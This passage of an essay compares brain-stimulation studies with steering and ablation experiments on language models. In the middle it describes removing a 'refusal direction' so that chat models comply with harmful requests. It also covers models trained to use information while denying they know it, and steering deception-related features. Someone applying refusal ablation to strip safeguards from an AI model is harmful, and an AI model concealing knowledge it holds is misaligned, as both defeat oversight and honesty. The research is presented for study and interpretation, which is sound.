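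Raccah, Block and Fox (2021) argue in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* that the stimulation results count against the first two groups. If the prefrontal cortex helps to constitute what a patient sees, stimulating it should alter what she is seeing at the time. For example, her doctor's face might change as she looks at it. Stimulating the face areas of the temporal lobe does this, but stimulating the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, hardly ever has any effect that patients report.

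There are exceptions, but few fit the prediction. Some patients reported thoughts with no visual content, such as one about a game that children play in summer. Others saw things that weren't there. The closest match is a patient who said his doctor's face kept turning into another face, with and without glasses or a hat. But he had already seen similar faces while looking at the doctor's white coat, so he may have been hallucinating faces instead of seeing the real one distorted. Raccah and colleagues know of no other possible case in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

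Naccache, Changeux and colleagues replied in 2021 that the same evidence points to an essential role for the prefrontal cortex in consciousness. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* cites the papers by Fox and Raccah as support, because prefrontal stimulation does sometimes produce conscious experiences. But the sites that respond reliably are in the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, and stimulating them mostly produces emotions, smells and bodily feelings. These results don't show that the prefrontal cortex makes ordinary vision conscious.

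A better reply is that electrical current may be the wrong tool for studying the prefrontal cortex. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring spots in the visual field, so exciting them together produces something coherent, a flash. Neighbouring prefrontal cells may respond to quite different things, so exciting them together may produce only noise. Raccah and colleagues accept that this could lower the response rate, but argue that noise should still disturb the patient's perception if perception depends on the area. That depends on how widely the brain spreads the information, because disturbing one small patch of a large network may have little effect.

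Patients may also miss the effects of stimulation. Clinicians usually ask an open question, such as whether anything changed, while the patient is doing nothing. In 2005 Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues instead had patients mark the middle of a line during surgery. When the team stimulated a pathway between the parietal and frontal lobes, patients placed the mark too far to the right, as people do when they neglect the left side of space. An idle patient might well have reported nothing. The problem is worse if the prefrontal cortex is needed to notice and report changes, since stimulating it could then disrupt both an experience and the ability to tell that something is wrong with it.

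Removing a brain region doesn't settle whether the system needs it either. Surgeons have removed large parts of the prefrontal cortex without obvious loss of consciousness, but they have rarely removed all of it on both sides. Careful testing also reveals deficits that aren't apparent in conversation. Fleming and colleagues (2014) found that patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex did a visual task about as well as other people but were worse at telling when they had got it wrong.

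The silent sites are therefore good evidence against one version of the theory, in which a patch of lateral prefrontal cortex holds a copy of the scene much as the visual cortex does, but poor evidence about whether seeing needs the prefrontal cortex in some more distributed way. Recordings made inside the skull carry more weight here because they don't depend on silence, and *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of them, finds the results broadly consistent with perceptual consciousness having its basis in sensory areas beyond the primary ones. To get better evidence from stimulation, researchers would need to have patients do a demanding visual task while the current is on.

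### Pushing and removing the same thing in a model

In a model, the researcher can strengthen a direction, remove it and compare the two on the same prompts. To remove a direction v from an activation h, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

Here h·v is the sum of the products of matching numbers. In the wedding example, h is (4, 4, 2) and v is (2, −1, 2), so h·v is 8 and ‖v‖² is 9. Subtracting 8/9 of v from h leaves (2.2, 4.9, 0.2), which reduces the activation's position along the wedding direction from 2.7 to 0.

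Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used both tests in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each of 13 chat models, they found a single direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it at every layer made them comply with harmful ones. Together, these results are much better evidence that the models normally use the direction than either would be alone.

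The choice of zero needs some care. The two texts that weren't about weddings lay at −0.7 and 0.7 along the wedding direction, so 0 is a normal position for ordinary text. Suppose that on some other direction all natural texts lie between 10 and 14. Moving an activation to 0 there is a large, abnormal change, and the model may fail because later layers have never received such a value, even if the direction carries no useful information. Moving the activation to the average, 12, removes the differences between texts without this side effect. If the behaviour still suffers, that is stronger evidence that it depends on the direction.

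### Emotion neurons in audio models

In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) applied both tests to single neurons, the individual units inside a layer. They used three models that take in speech and produce text. For each clip, the model had to choose the speaker's emotion from a list.

The researchers first recorded how often each neuron was active during clips that the model had classified correctly. They then used several methods to pick 0.5% of the neurons for each emotion. One method took the neurons that were active most often during clips of that emotion. Another took the neurons with the largest margin between their activity rates for their top emotion and the runner-up. A neuron that is active on 60% of tokens in angry clips and 40% in sad ones has a margin of 20 points for anger. A neuron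 that is active on 95% of tokens in angry clips and 94% in sad ones has a margin of only 1 point, though the first method would rank it higher for anger.

To switch a neuron off, they set its gate, the value that controls how much it passes on, to zero. To amplify it, they multiplied the gate by 1 + α. At α = 1, the gate moves exactly as far as when they switch it off, but in the other direction. In Audio Flamingo 3, accuracy changed by these numbers of percentage points, averaged over three sets of recordings:

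| Neurons | Amplified: own emotion | Amplified: other emotions | Off: own emotion | Off: other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | +3.35 | −0.72 | −14.63 | +0.70 |
| Most often active | −0.18 | −0.04 | −34.62 | −35.30 |
| Random | −0.20 | does not apply | −0.13 | does not apply |

Amplifying the margin neurons affects the model, which also needs them, while the random neurons have no effect when amplified and the model can do without them. Amplifying the neurons in the middle row did almost nothing, but switching them off ruined the model's performance on every emotion. They resemble brain tissue that produces no response when stimulated but is still necessary. A researcher who only amplified these neurons would have dismissed them as irrelevant, and one who only switched off the "anger" set and tested only angry clips would have wrongly concluded that those neurons were specific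 to anger.

In the middle row, switching off the most active neurons lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score by only about 7 points and hardly affected Kimi-Audio. Some of the damage may also come from the abnormal setting, because zero is an unusual value for a neuron that is nearly always on.

The results for the margin neurons were more consistent. In all three models, switching them off lowered the score for the matching emotion by 11 to 15 points, while amplifying them raised it by only 2 to 3.4. The gain was smaller because amplifying multiplies a neuron's activity, so it can strengthen a response that the clip has already caused but can't activate a neuron that is close to zero. A stronger response also can't improve the answer if the model already recognises the emotion in the clip. Switching off more than 0.5% of the neurons made the drop larger, but it increasingly affected the other emotions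 as well.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the loss as evidence that these neurons are important for recognising the emotion. The model could also have become less likely to give that answer in general. Suppose a model answers "angry" for 60 of 100 angry clips and wrongly does so for 20 of 100 others. After the researchers switch off its anger neurons, the figures are 45 and 11. Accuracy on angry clips has dropped by 15 points, but d′, a standard measure of how well a listener can tell two kinds of sound apart regardless of any bias towards one answer, is 1.1 both times. In this example, the model distinguishes angry clips from others as well as before, but it answers "angry" less often.

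Such a reluctance would produce the small gains on other emotions in the table, and the margin neurons showed the same pattern in the other two models. Counting how often the models gave each wrong answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

The fourth combination, responsive but not needed, is probably the one that matters most for steering. Srivastav's experiments come close to an example. Steering in the middle layers could change the language of an answer, but removing the language component there did not. The two tests weren't matched, so they don't prove that the model can do without the component, but a researcher with only the steering results could easily have assumed that the model needs it.

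### Models that repair the damage

Removing a part may also do no harm because another part takes over, as the rescue layers did in the study of plus and minus signs. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed single attention layers while a model was recalling facts, and later layers often contributed more to the right answer as a result. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training and so could be expected to produce backups.

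A brain that compensates for a tumour has months or years to change. The model's backup already exists and responds within the calculation of a single token, without any learning or change in connections.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect across model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot from prompt to prompt and sometimes overshot. They traced part of it to the way models rescale activations. Suppose an activation is (6, 0, 8), which has length 10, and the first number favours the right answer. Rescaling the activation to length 1 makes that number 0.6. If a component that supplied 3 of the 6 is removed, the activation becomes (3, 0, 8), its length falls to about 8.5, and the rescaled first number is 0.35. It would have been 0.30 if the length hadn't changed. Rescaling therefore offsets about a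 sixth of the loss, even though no other component compensates for the missing one.

A researcher can detect such repair by comparing how much the component itself adds to the right answer's score in a normal run with how far that score falls when the component is removed. If a component adds 2.0 and the score falls by only 0.6, other parts of the calculation made up the remaining 1.4. Reporting only the 0.6 would understate what the component normally does, though it would correctly describe how much the model depends on it.

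Models can also recover from steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes began an off-topic answer, then stopped and started a better one while the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often. The researchers identified 26 features that were active during off-topic text. Removing them reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, so these features contribute to the recovery, but most of it remained without them.

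A model that recovers may not have detected the steering. It may have read its own off-topic words and corrected them as it would correct anyone's. Either way, recovery affects how a steering experiment should be scored, because a grader who sees only the first sentence of an answer may count a success where one who reads to the end would count a failure. A weak average effect could therefore come from a vector that does little or from one whose strong effect the model later undoes.

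### Finding a necessary part without learning what it does

Even a flawless removal experiment can mislead researchers. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that ran early video games. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods of neuroscience gave the right answer.

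They removed each transistor in turn and tested whether the chip could still start up three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, and a similar number were necessary for all three games. The rest were necessary for two games or, in a few cases, just one. By the usual logic, a transistor necessary only for *Donkey Kong* would be specialized for running that game.

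No transistor is dedicated to a particular game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and one game happens to use a certain operation at a point where another doesn't. The experiment had no noise or missing data, covered every part of the system, and correctly identified which transistors each game needed. The mistake was to describe the transistors in terms of the behaviours the researchers had chosen to test.

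The anger neurons could easily be a case of this. Angry people tend to speak loudly, so neurons that respond to loudness would be more active during angry clips. Switching them off would make the model worse at recognising anger, and amplifying them would make it answer "angry" more often. Zhao and colleagues found that neurons chosen on one set of recordings often affected the same emotion in another set, so the effect is less likely to be a quirk of one set. Loudness could still explain it, because people shout when they are angry in every set. A researcher could test this by playing the model loud, happy speech and quiet, angry speech and seeing which the neurons respond to.

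## Judging whether evoked content was stored or made up on the spot

Some patients report a particular voice or a particular room, rather than just a flash or a twitch, and they often say they know it from their own past. The current has no content, so the voice or room must have come from the patient. The current may have brought back a stored memory, or it may have caused a crude sensation that the patient's brain turned into a scene on the spot. The same question arises when a steered model states a fact or describes an experience.

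### Penfield's record of experience

In 1934 Penfield operated on a 14-year-old girl, J. V., whose seizures always began with a fright connected with a childhood memory. When he stimulated the upper part of her right temporal lobe, according to Sjöberg, she cried out that a lot of people were yelling at her for doing something wrong. She didn't mention hearing her mother and brothers until she was questioned.

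Penfield collected such cases for almost thirty years, and he and Phanor Perot published the full set in 1963 in *The Brain's Record of Auditory and Visual Experience*. They had stimulated the temporal lobe in 520 patients, and 40 of them (7.7%) had what Penfield called experiential responses.

Several features of these responses impressed Penfield, as van der Linden and Ridderinkhof (2025) recount in *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*. The experience stopped as soon as the current did and returned when he switched the current back on. It was usually trivial, such as a visit to a bakery or a conversation with a piano playing in the background. He thought each one was a single recollection, never a blend of several. He concluded that the brain keeps a permanent record of the stream of consciousness, and he compared the effect of the electrode to starting a film with a soundtrack.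 He didn't think the record was under the electrode, and a passage quoted in *cortical probing and hallucinations* places it some distance away, probably in the upper brainstem.

In his textbook *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), the psychologist Ulric Neisser rejected three inferences in this reasoning: that the scenes must be memories because they feel familiar, that they must be accurate because they are vivid, and that the record must be complete because they include trivial events. Feelings of familiarity are often mistaken in everyday life, the images people see while falling asleep can be just as vivid, and remembering some trivial events doesn't show that no others are lost. He thought the scenes were more like dreams, which the brain puts together as it goes.

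*On the Permanence of Stored Information in the Human Brain* (Loftus and Loftus, 1980) re-examined Penfield's cases. His conclusion was widely accepted by then. Of the psychologists the Loftuses surveyed, 84% believed that everything people learn stays in the brain permanently, even if some of it can't be retrieved. The patients' own words gave this belief little support. One woman, whose responses also appear in Heeger's *Perception Lecture Notes*, heard a mother calling her little boy. The patient first placed the scene in her own neighbourhood. When Penfield later stimulated the same site again, she heard the same woman, but now at a lumberyard, where she said she had hardly ever been. A replayed recording would have kept the same setting.

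Other reports describe things that the patient could not have perceived. The textbook page *brain stimulation* mentions a woman who relived giving birth while watching herself from above, and a patient who heard both sides of a telephone call from across the room. People often picture real events from the outside when they remember them, so the view from above doesn't prove that the woman's experience was made up. It does mean that her brain had reworked the event, so the experience was not a replay.

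In 1951, the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie lay under Penfield's operating table to record every word. He heard some patients relive an event, others remember one from a distance, and others describe a general impression that seemed to combine many occasions. These reports don't fit the film comparison either, and the general impressions contradict Penfield's claim that the experiences were never blends.

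Critics also point out that the responses were rare. This is evidence against the idea that the brain keeps a complete record that an electrode can easily play back, but it doesn't show whether the 40 patients were remembering real events. Checking this would have meant comparing their reports with a diary, a photograph or a witness's account, and Penfield had none of these for any of the scenes.

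### What the later cases add

*Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation* (Curot, Busigny and colleagues, 2017) reviews 80 years of reports of memory-like experiences under stimulation, adds the team's own cases, and sorts the experiences by type of memory. According to Sjöberg, the review and its database put the number of patients in the published literature at about 112. Most of the experiences had little detail. Only a few were episodic memories, which are memories of a specific event. Many of the others were personal facts or a vague sense of familiarity.

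The type of memory depended largely on the site. Of the stimulations that evoked memories, 94.1% were in the temporal lobe, although surgeons had also stimulated the frontal and parietal lobes. Stimulating the rhinal cortex, which borders the hippocampus, mostly brought up personal facts, and only stimulating the hippocampus itself produced episodic memories. This agrees with a 1982 study by Pierre Gloor and colleagues, who found no such experiences unless the limbic system, a set of deep structures that includes the hippocampus, became active. The current Penfield applied to the brain's outer surface may therefore have had to spread inwards before a patient remembered anything.

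A vague report could come from either a stored memory or a scene made up on the spot. The brain may produce only a sketch when it makes up a scene, but real memories also fade into general knowledge as they age. In the notes to the database behind their review, Curot, Busigny and colleagues (2019) suggest that this fading is why so many reports were vague. Vagueness is strong evidence only against Penfield's idea that the brain keeps a complete and detailed record of experience.

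Sjöberg argues for the first explanation, using a theory of how people decide where a thought came from. In this theory, memories aren't labelled with a time and place, so people judge a thought's source from its qualities and from what seems plausible, usually without noticing. Suppose a doctor asks a patient to remember "rabbit, watch, truck", and the patient later recalls "rabbit, watch" and then thinks of "bicycle". If he judges that "bicycle" came from the doctor, he has a false memory, even though he is sincere.

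Stimulation could interfere at either stage, by putting something into the patient's mind or by making the patient worse at judging where it came from. J. V.'s case would fit the first. The stimulated spot borders the auditory cortex, which handles sound, so the current may have made her hear a noise that she first took for shouting and then, when someone asked, for her family. All the memories of voices and music in the 2017 review came from sites like hers, around the edge of the auditory cortex.

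The best evidence for Sjöberg's view comes from tests with known answers. In 1982 Fried and colleagues showed patients faces and slanted lines during surgery, distracted them, and then asked them to pick out what they had seen. Current in the superior temporal gyrus, the area being stimulated when J. V. heard the shouting, made patients more likely to choose faces or lines they had never seen. Other studies that stimulated patients only while they were trying to remember also found more false recognitions and no improvement in memory.

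We would expect current in a region that takes part in remembering both to evoke real memories and to cause recognition errors. Sjöberg's further claim that memory-like experiences are themselves recognition errors therefore doesn't follow from the fact that both come from the same regions.

In one trial, doctors stimulated the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, in 42 people with Alzheimer's disease, and 20 of them had flashbacks. At 7 volts, one patient remembered helping a man find something on his property, and at 10 volts he added that it had happened at night around Halloween. The extra detail may mean that stronger current brought back more of a real memory, or that a patient who is asked again fills in more of the story. The treatment gave the group no stable benefit on standard memory tests. Sjöberg rightly counts this against the idea that stimulation enhances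 memory, but it is only weak evidence against the flashbacks being real, because involuntarily recalling one real memory would do little to help a patient remember a word list.

Surgeons still stimulate awake patients every week, yet Curot, Roux and colleagues (2020) found no surgical report of evoked memories since Penfield's. In *Awake Craniotomy and Memory Induction Through Electrical Stimulation*, they attribute this mainly to different anaesthetics, shorter operations, different current settings and too little questioning of patients afterwards. They doubt that the stimulation sites, the illness or the tasks explain it.

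How a surgeon questions patients can bias reports of memories in either direction. A surgeon who never asks about memories will miss real ones, but one who is fascinated by them may, as Sjöberg suspects, prompt patients to turn a stray image into a memory. The sham trials of Fox and Parvizi, described earlier, limit how much prompting alone can explain, because patients who received no current sometimes reported a tingle or a smell but never anything elaborate. Prompting could still shape an experience that the current had started.

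Much of Penfield's observation holds up. Current in the temporal lobe can make people experience something that feels like their own past, and the kind of memory it resembles depends partly on the site. Some of the material is probably stored. In one later patient, stimulating a single site in the temporal lobe brought up memories of high school, and activity at that site was also distinctive when the patient remembered high school without stimulation. That looks like access to a theme, though, rather than to a recording of one afternoon. There is no good evidence for a permanent record. Toulouse iEEG's *Memstim* project is now examining the "tape-recorder myth" and the claim that stimulation activates memories in predictable ways.

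### When the conversation supplies the content

In the mid-1950s the psychiatrist George Mahl studied what patients were thinking and talking about when the current came on, which Penfield had largely ignored. He worked with Delgado and others on at least four patients, two of whom showed little or no response. The main evidence comes from a 27-year-old woman with epilepsy, whose case Mahl, Rothenberg and colleagues published in 1964. She had electrodes in her temporal lobe for more than two weeks, which left time for long interviews.

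According to van der Linden and Ridderinkhof, stimulation made people appear in one woman's mind and talk to her. Sometimes this felt like a thought, sometimes like a vivid memory and sometimes almost like a hallucination. Words also came into her mind when nobody was speaking. Some were remarks she remembered, some were nonsense or swear words, and some she could not or would not repeat. Mahl and Rothenberg concluded that the current had not played back a stored scene, and proposed that it had put her into a dreamlike state in which whatever was already on her mind, consciously or not, could take the form of a voice or an image. On this account, her experiences mixed memories with other thoughts.

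The observations come from one woman, and the researchers based their explanation, a dreamlike state, on Freud's theory of dreams. They also didn't choose the conversation topics at random, so any match between a voice and the conversation could have come from chance or generous interpretation. An earlier study by the same group had at least one good safeguard, which was that the interviewer didn't know when the current would come on.

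In a stricter version, a coin toss before each trial would decide whether the patient talks about school or about cooking, and the team would then stimulate the same site with the same current. Raters who don't know the topic would read what the patient reported. If the reports follow the topic, the site doesn't hold one fixed scene. The memories could still be real, because talking about school helps people remember school. Mahl's work is therefore an argument against a fixed recording at a fixed place, but it leaves open whether the reports were built from stored memories.

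### Steering and context add up

A steered model is also always in the middle of a text, and the prompt helps determine what steering does. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of prompts and steering in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In-context learning is when a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

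The experiment measured how often a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave answers that matched a persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The model was asked whether it would make certain statements, for example that it would do whatever it takes to get what it wants. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers in the persona's style. At the same time, the experimenters steered the model towards or away from the persona using a difference between average activations.

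Their formula treats the model as if it held a belief about whether the persona applies:

log odds = a·m + b + γNᵏ

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the matching answer's probability to the other answer's probability. The steering strength is m, and the number of examples is N. The model's log odds without steering or examples are b, each unit of steering adds a, and γ sets how much the examples add. The exponent k is less than 1, so each further example adds less than the last.

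Suppose, with numbers invented for easy arithmetic, that a = 2, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and k = 0.5. With 16 examples and no steering, the log odds are −4 + 0.5 × 4 = −2, which is a probability of 12%. The other combinations work out like this:

| | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.8% | 12% |
| Steering at m = 1 | 12% | 50% |

The steering adds 2 to the log odds in both columns, but it raises the probability by 10 points in the first and 38 in the second. Someone comparing percentages would wrongly conclude that the vector had become more powerful. The probability is 12% both with examples alone and with steering alone, so a single output is little evidence of which one produced it.

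The formula also predicts the point where the model switches over, which is where the log odds reach zero. This happens at N = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/k), which is 64 examples without steering and 16 with it. In the real data, predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.97, and predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many questions, so we can learn little from it about any one answer. It also fails when steering is too strong.

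"Belief" is a convenient name for a number inferred from the answers. The experiment does show that the model drew on knowledge it already had. The matching answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that merely favoured "yes" would have gained on one half and lost on the other. The vector also can't have contained the separate answers, because the same one went into every question. The model had to read each statement and work out what such a person would say. But it could know how a psychopath would answer without being inclined to answer that way, just as a novelist can write a murderer's dialogue. The steering reveals the knowledge, while b measures how inclined the model is without steering, and for these personas it started low.

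Bigelow and colleagues also suggest that steering can't change a model's belief in a concept that the model doesn't represent at all. They give this as one possible reason why steering had no clear effect on the small model Phi-4-mini, but they also say the vector may just have been a poor one.

### Planting a fact to get an answer key

Penfield couldn't check whether the scenes his patients described had happened, but a researcher can choose some of what a model is trained on. One copy of a model gets further training on documents that mention an invented island whose ferry leaves at 6:40. A second copy trains on the same documents with the time changed to 8:15, and a third is trained on neither version. The researcher then steers all three with the same vector and asks about the ferry.

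Suppose 80 of 100 answers from each copy give a time. If the first copy gives 6:40 in 35 of its answers, and the other two give it in one each, about 34 of those 35 answers depended on stored content. The first copy's other 45 times were made up, and they may well sound just as confident. Without the third copy, a researcher might take all 80 for recall. Models make the same kind of error as in those 45 answers when they confidently name the wrong concept after an injection.

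The vector has to come from text that doesn't mention the ferry or its timetable. Otherwise the answer may come from the vector rather than from what the model had stored. The prompt shouldn't give away the answer either. If it offers 6:40 as an option, the untrained copy has a good chance of picking it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a real experiment of this general kind in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared models' activations before and after extra training on a narrow subject, using the first few tokens of random text. When they added the difference to the trained model's activations, it produced text that resembled the extra training material in format and general content. Neither the prompt nor the random text had anything to do with the subject, so the content must have come from the extra training.

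This finding has two limits. The steered text resembled the training material but didn't reproduce it, so a particular sentence could still be made up around a real theme, like the high-school memories. The trace was also unusually easy to find, and most of it disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the extra training. Facts that a model picked up from a few pages among trillions of words are probably harder to bring out by steering.

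Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that models often treated planted facts much like things they really knew, but that planted claims contradicting basic knowledge were fragile and looked different internally. A made-up ferry timetable is therefore a better test than a claim that contradicts basic physics.

Most steering papers don't include both a trained and an untrained copy of the model. An easier check is to repeat the steered run with different random seeds and a reworded prompt, and see which details stay the same. If the ferry leaves at a different time in every run, the model is inventing the time, much as the mother's voice moved to the lumberyard. A detail that stays the same is harder to interpret, because it may be stored or may just be the most typical thing to write. For example, a model asked to name a French waiter may say "Pierre" every time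 without having stored a particular waiter.

### Steered claims of experience

One much-discussed result rests on reports that can't be checked against known answers. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt told chat models to keep focusing on their own attention and then asked them about experience. Models from several companies often replied that they were having experiences, but almost never did so with ordinary control prompts.

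The researchers then steered a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using features that software had labelled as related to deception and role-play. The model's answers included a claim to be conscious 96% of the time when they suppressed these features and 16% of the time when they amplified them. If such claims were a performance, amplifying the features should have made them more common. Suppressing the same features also made the model's answers more accurate on a test of common misconceptions. Berg and colleagues see this as a reason to take seriously the possibility that the model's denials of consciousness are the performance.

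The steering clearly changed the answers, but the model's claim to be conscious has three possible explanations. The model may have an internal state that it normally denies. It may have learned from human writing that speakers who talk about their attention are conscious, and developers may have trained it to deny this about itself, so weakening the denial would make it describe itself as human speakers do. Or it may have built the claim from the prompt, which had just asked it to behave like someone meditating. All three explanations predict more claims when the denial is weaker, but only the first would make the claim a report of the model's internal state.

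The control prompts don't settle this. Suppressing the features had little effect there, but steering could still push the model toward claiming consciousness equally in every context. Going from 16% to 96% multiplies the odds by 126. If steering and context add up in log odds, as they did for Bigelow and colleagues, the same push would raise a claim that occurs once in 10,000 answers to only about 1.2%, which a few dozen trials would probably miss. The null result is therefore what one would expect if steering had the same effect everywhere and the original prompt accounted for most of the increase in log odds.

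The gain in accuracy is better evidence, but the argument relies heavily on it. Researchers know whether sugar makes children hyperactive, so they can tell that suppression helped on that question, but they can't check the answer about experience in the same way. A change that makes a model less likely to repeat popular errors could also make it less likely to repeat the stock denial it learned in training, whether or not that denial is true.

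Planting facts in models could help distinguish stored content from invented content. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A researcher could train one copy of a model on a password and train it to deny knowing one, train a second copy only on the denial, and then suppress the features in both. If the first copy gives the right password and the second still denies knowing one, suppression reveals stored information. If the second copy also claims to know a password and makes one up, suppression just weakens denials, including true ones.

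A clean result on passwords would make the first reading of the 96% more plausible but wouldn't establish it, because a model can learn a password from a document, while nobody knows what would have to be present in a model for a claim of experience to be true.

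## Telling an induced urge from a forced output

Stimulation can change what a subject does as well as what it says, and then it is hard to tell whether the subject has a new aim or is only producing a new output. When current makes a patient's hand close, she may want to grip something, or the current may have driven the muscles without involving her wishes. Likewise, a steered model may book a cheap train because it now chooses whatever saves money, or because the vector has made the word "cheap" more likely. The two cases can look identical on a single trial. They differ when the usual means of reaching the result stop working, because a system with an aim will then reach it by other means.

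### Wanting to move and moving

Stimulation has separated the wish to act from the act itself in several ways:

| Site | Patients with the effect | What a patient said | What happened in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | 1 | "your electricity is stronger than my will" | The hand closed although the patient tried to keep it open |
| Supplementary motor area | 4 of 13 | "Urge to move right arm" | Little or nothing at low current, often a full movement at higher current |
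| Inferior parietal cortex | 4 | "I felt a desire to lick my lips" | Nothing, even when patients believed they had moved |
| Midcingulate cortex | 2 | "push harder, push harder" | Chest sensations and a stronger heartbeat |

The motor cortex patient is the clearest case of a forced output. Delgado places the motor area, where he stimulated this patient, in the left parietal cortex, but anatomists place it just in front, in the frontal lobe. The patient's right hand closed, starting with the first two fingers, and stayed closed until the five-second current ended. He knew the movement was involuntary, wasn't afraid, and went on talking. He made his remark about the electricity after Delgado warned him that the current was coming and asked him to keep his fingers straight.

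That request makes the case convincing even without the remark, because anyone in the room could see the patient's hand doing the opposite of what he was trying to do. But Delgado doesn't report the current, so we can't tell whether the patient could have resisted a weaker one, as the cat did when it jumped off the table at 1.5 mA.

### Urges at low current

The supplementary motor area is on the inner face of each hemisphere, in front of the part of the motor cortex that moves the leg. For *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation* (1991), Fried, Katz and colleagues placed strips of electrodes on and around this area in 13 people with epilepsy. While the patients named pictures, the team raised the current in steps of 0.5 or 1 mA, up to 10 mA. Stimulation produced a response at 129 of 299 sites, in most cases a visible movement. At six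 sites patients felt a movement that nobody could see, and at 15 they felt an urge to move or a sense that a movement was about to happen.

One patient's results show how the urges related to the movements:

| Lower current | Higher current |
|---|---|
| 4 mA: a need to do something with the right hand | 5 mA: the right arm made a pushing-away movement |
| 4 mA: an urge to move the right arm, and the elbow straightened slightly | 5 mA: the arm and fingers made a picking-up movement |
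| 5 mA: an urge to move the right thumb and index finger | 6 mA: the right shoulder turned inward |
| 4 mA: an urge to move the right leg inward | 5 mA: the right shoulder turned inward |

The first two rows suggest that an urge is the beginning of a movement that more current completes. The last row doesn't fit, because the patient wanted to move a leg and the shoulder moved instead. Stronger current reaches more tissue, so the shoulder movement may have come from neighbouring cells not involved in the urge. At another site in the same patient, the urges continued up to 10 mA with at most a slight bend of the elbow, so an urge there was probably not just a movement too weak to see.

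This patient accounts for eight of the 15 sites, so the evidence for urges is weaker than the total suggests. But many responsive sites were far from any lesion or seizure focus, and the team counted only responses without after-discharges.

Fried and colleagues knew of no earlier reports of such urges. They suspected that surgeons had missed the urges by raising the current too quickly to levels that produce movement, and that patients don't volunteer a feeling when everyone is watching their limbs. Similarly, a researcher who tests only steering strengths that change the final answer may never see that weaker steering changes which options the model considers.

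### A wish to move, followed by a false belief

In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported stimulating the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients strongly want to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same region on the left made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved or talked, although electrodes on their muscles recorded no activity.

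*Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, by the science journalist Ed Yong, quotes the patient who wanted to lick his lips. After stronger stimulation, he said: "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?", though he had done neither. Stimulating the premotor cortex had the reverse effect. One patient bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything, he said no.

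According to Yong, the parietal patients used words such as "will" and "desire" without prompting and experienced the intention as their own, whereas the urges in the 1991 study felt irresistible and foreign. The lack of prompting is a good answer to the worry about leading questions. The contrast in how the patients experienced the urges relies heavily on a few words. Most of the reports that Fried and colleagues printed mention only an urge to move some part of the body, and don't say whether the patient felt that the urge came from outside.

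A study with magnetic pulses appears to contradict the parietal result. In *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010) blocked movement and feeling in healthy volunteers, either in the arm with a tourniquet or in the legs with a spinal injection. They stimulated the volunteers' brains through the skull and asked them to rate any sensation of movement from 0 to 5. Pulses over the motor cortex and the upper premotor cortex made people feel that a motionless limb had moved, but pulses over the posterior parietal cortex, the control site, did not.

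This is only weak evidence against the idea that parietal stimulation can produce a wish to move. The volunteers rated a sensation of movement, and nobody asked them about intentions. The magnetic stimulation lasted half a second, compared with four seconds of electrical current in surgery. In three of the four parietal patients, the surgeons had also stimulated a spot further to the side. The fourth patient's site was close to the one in the magnetic study, but it was also near the tumour, which may have altered the surrounding cortex.

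Christensen and colleagues' stronger objection to the premotor result is that a patient whose arm bends should get signals back from the muscles, and healthy people easily notice even a single twitch caused by a magnetic pulse. In their own volunteers, before the tourniquet or injection, more twitches went with higher ratings of movement. The researchers suggest that tumours, or possibly sedatives, had impaired the patients who noticed nothing. If so, those patients' reports of wanting to move are also less reliable, at least as a guide to healthy brains.

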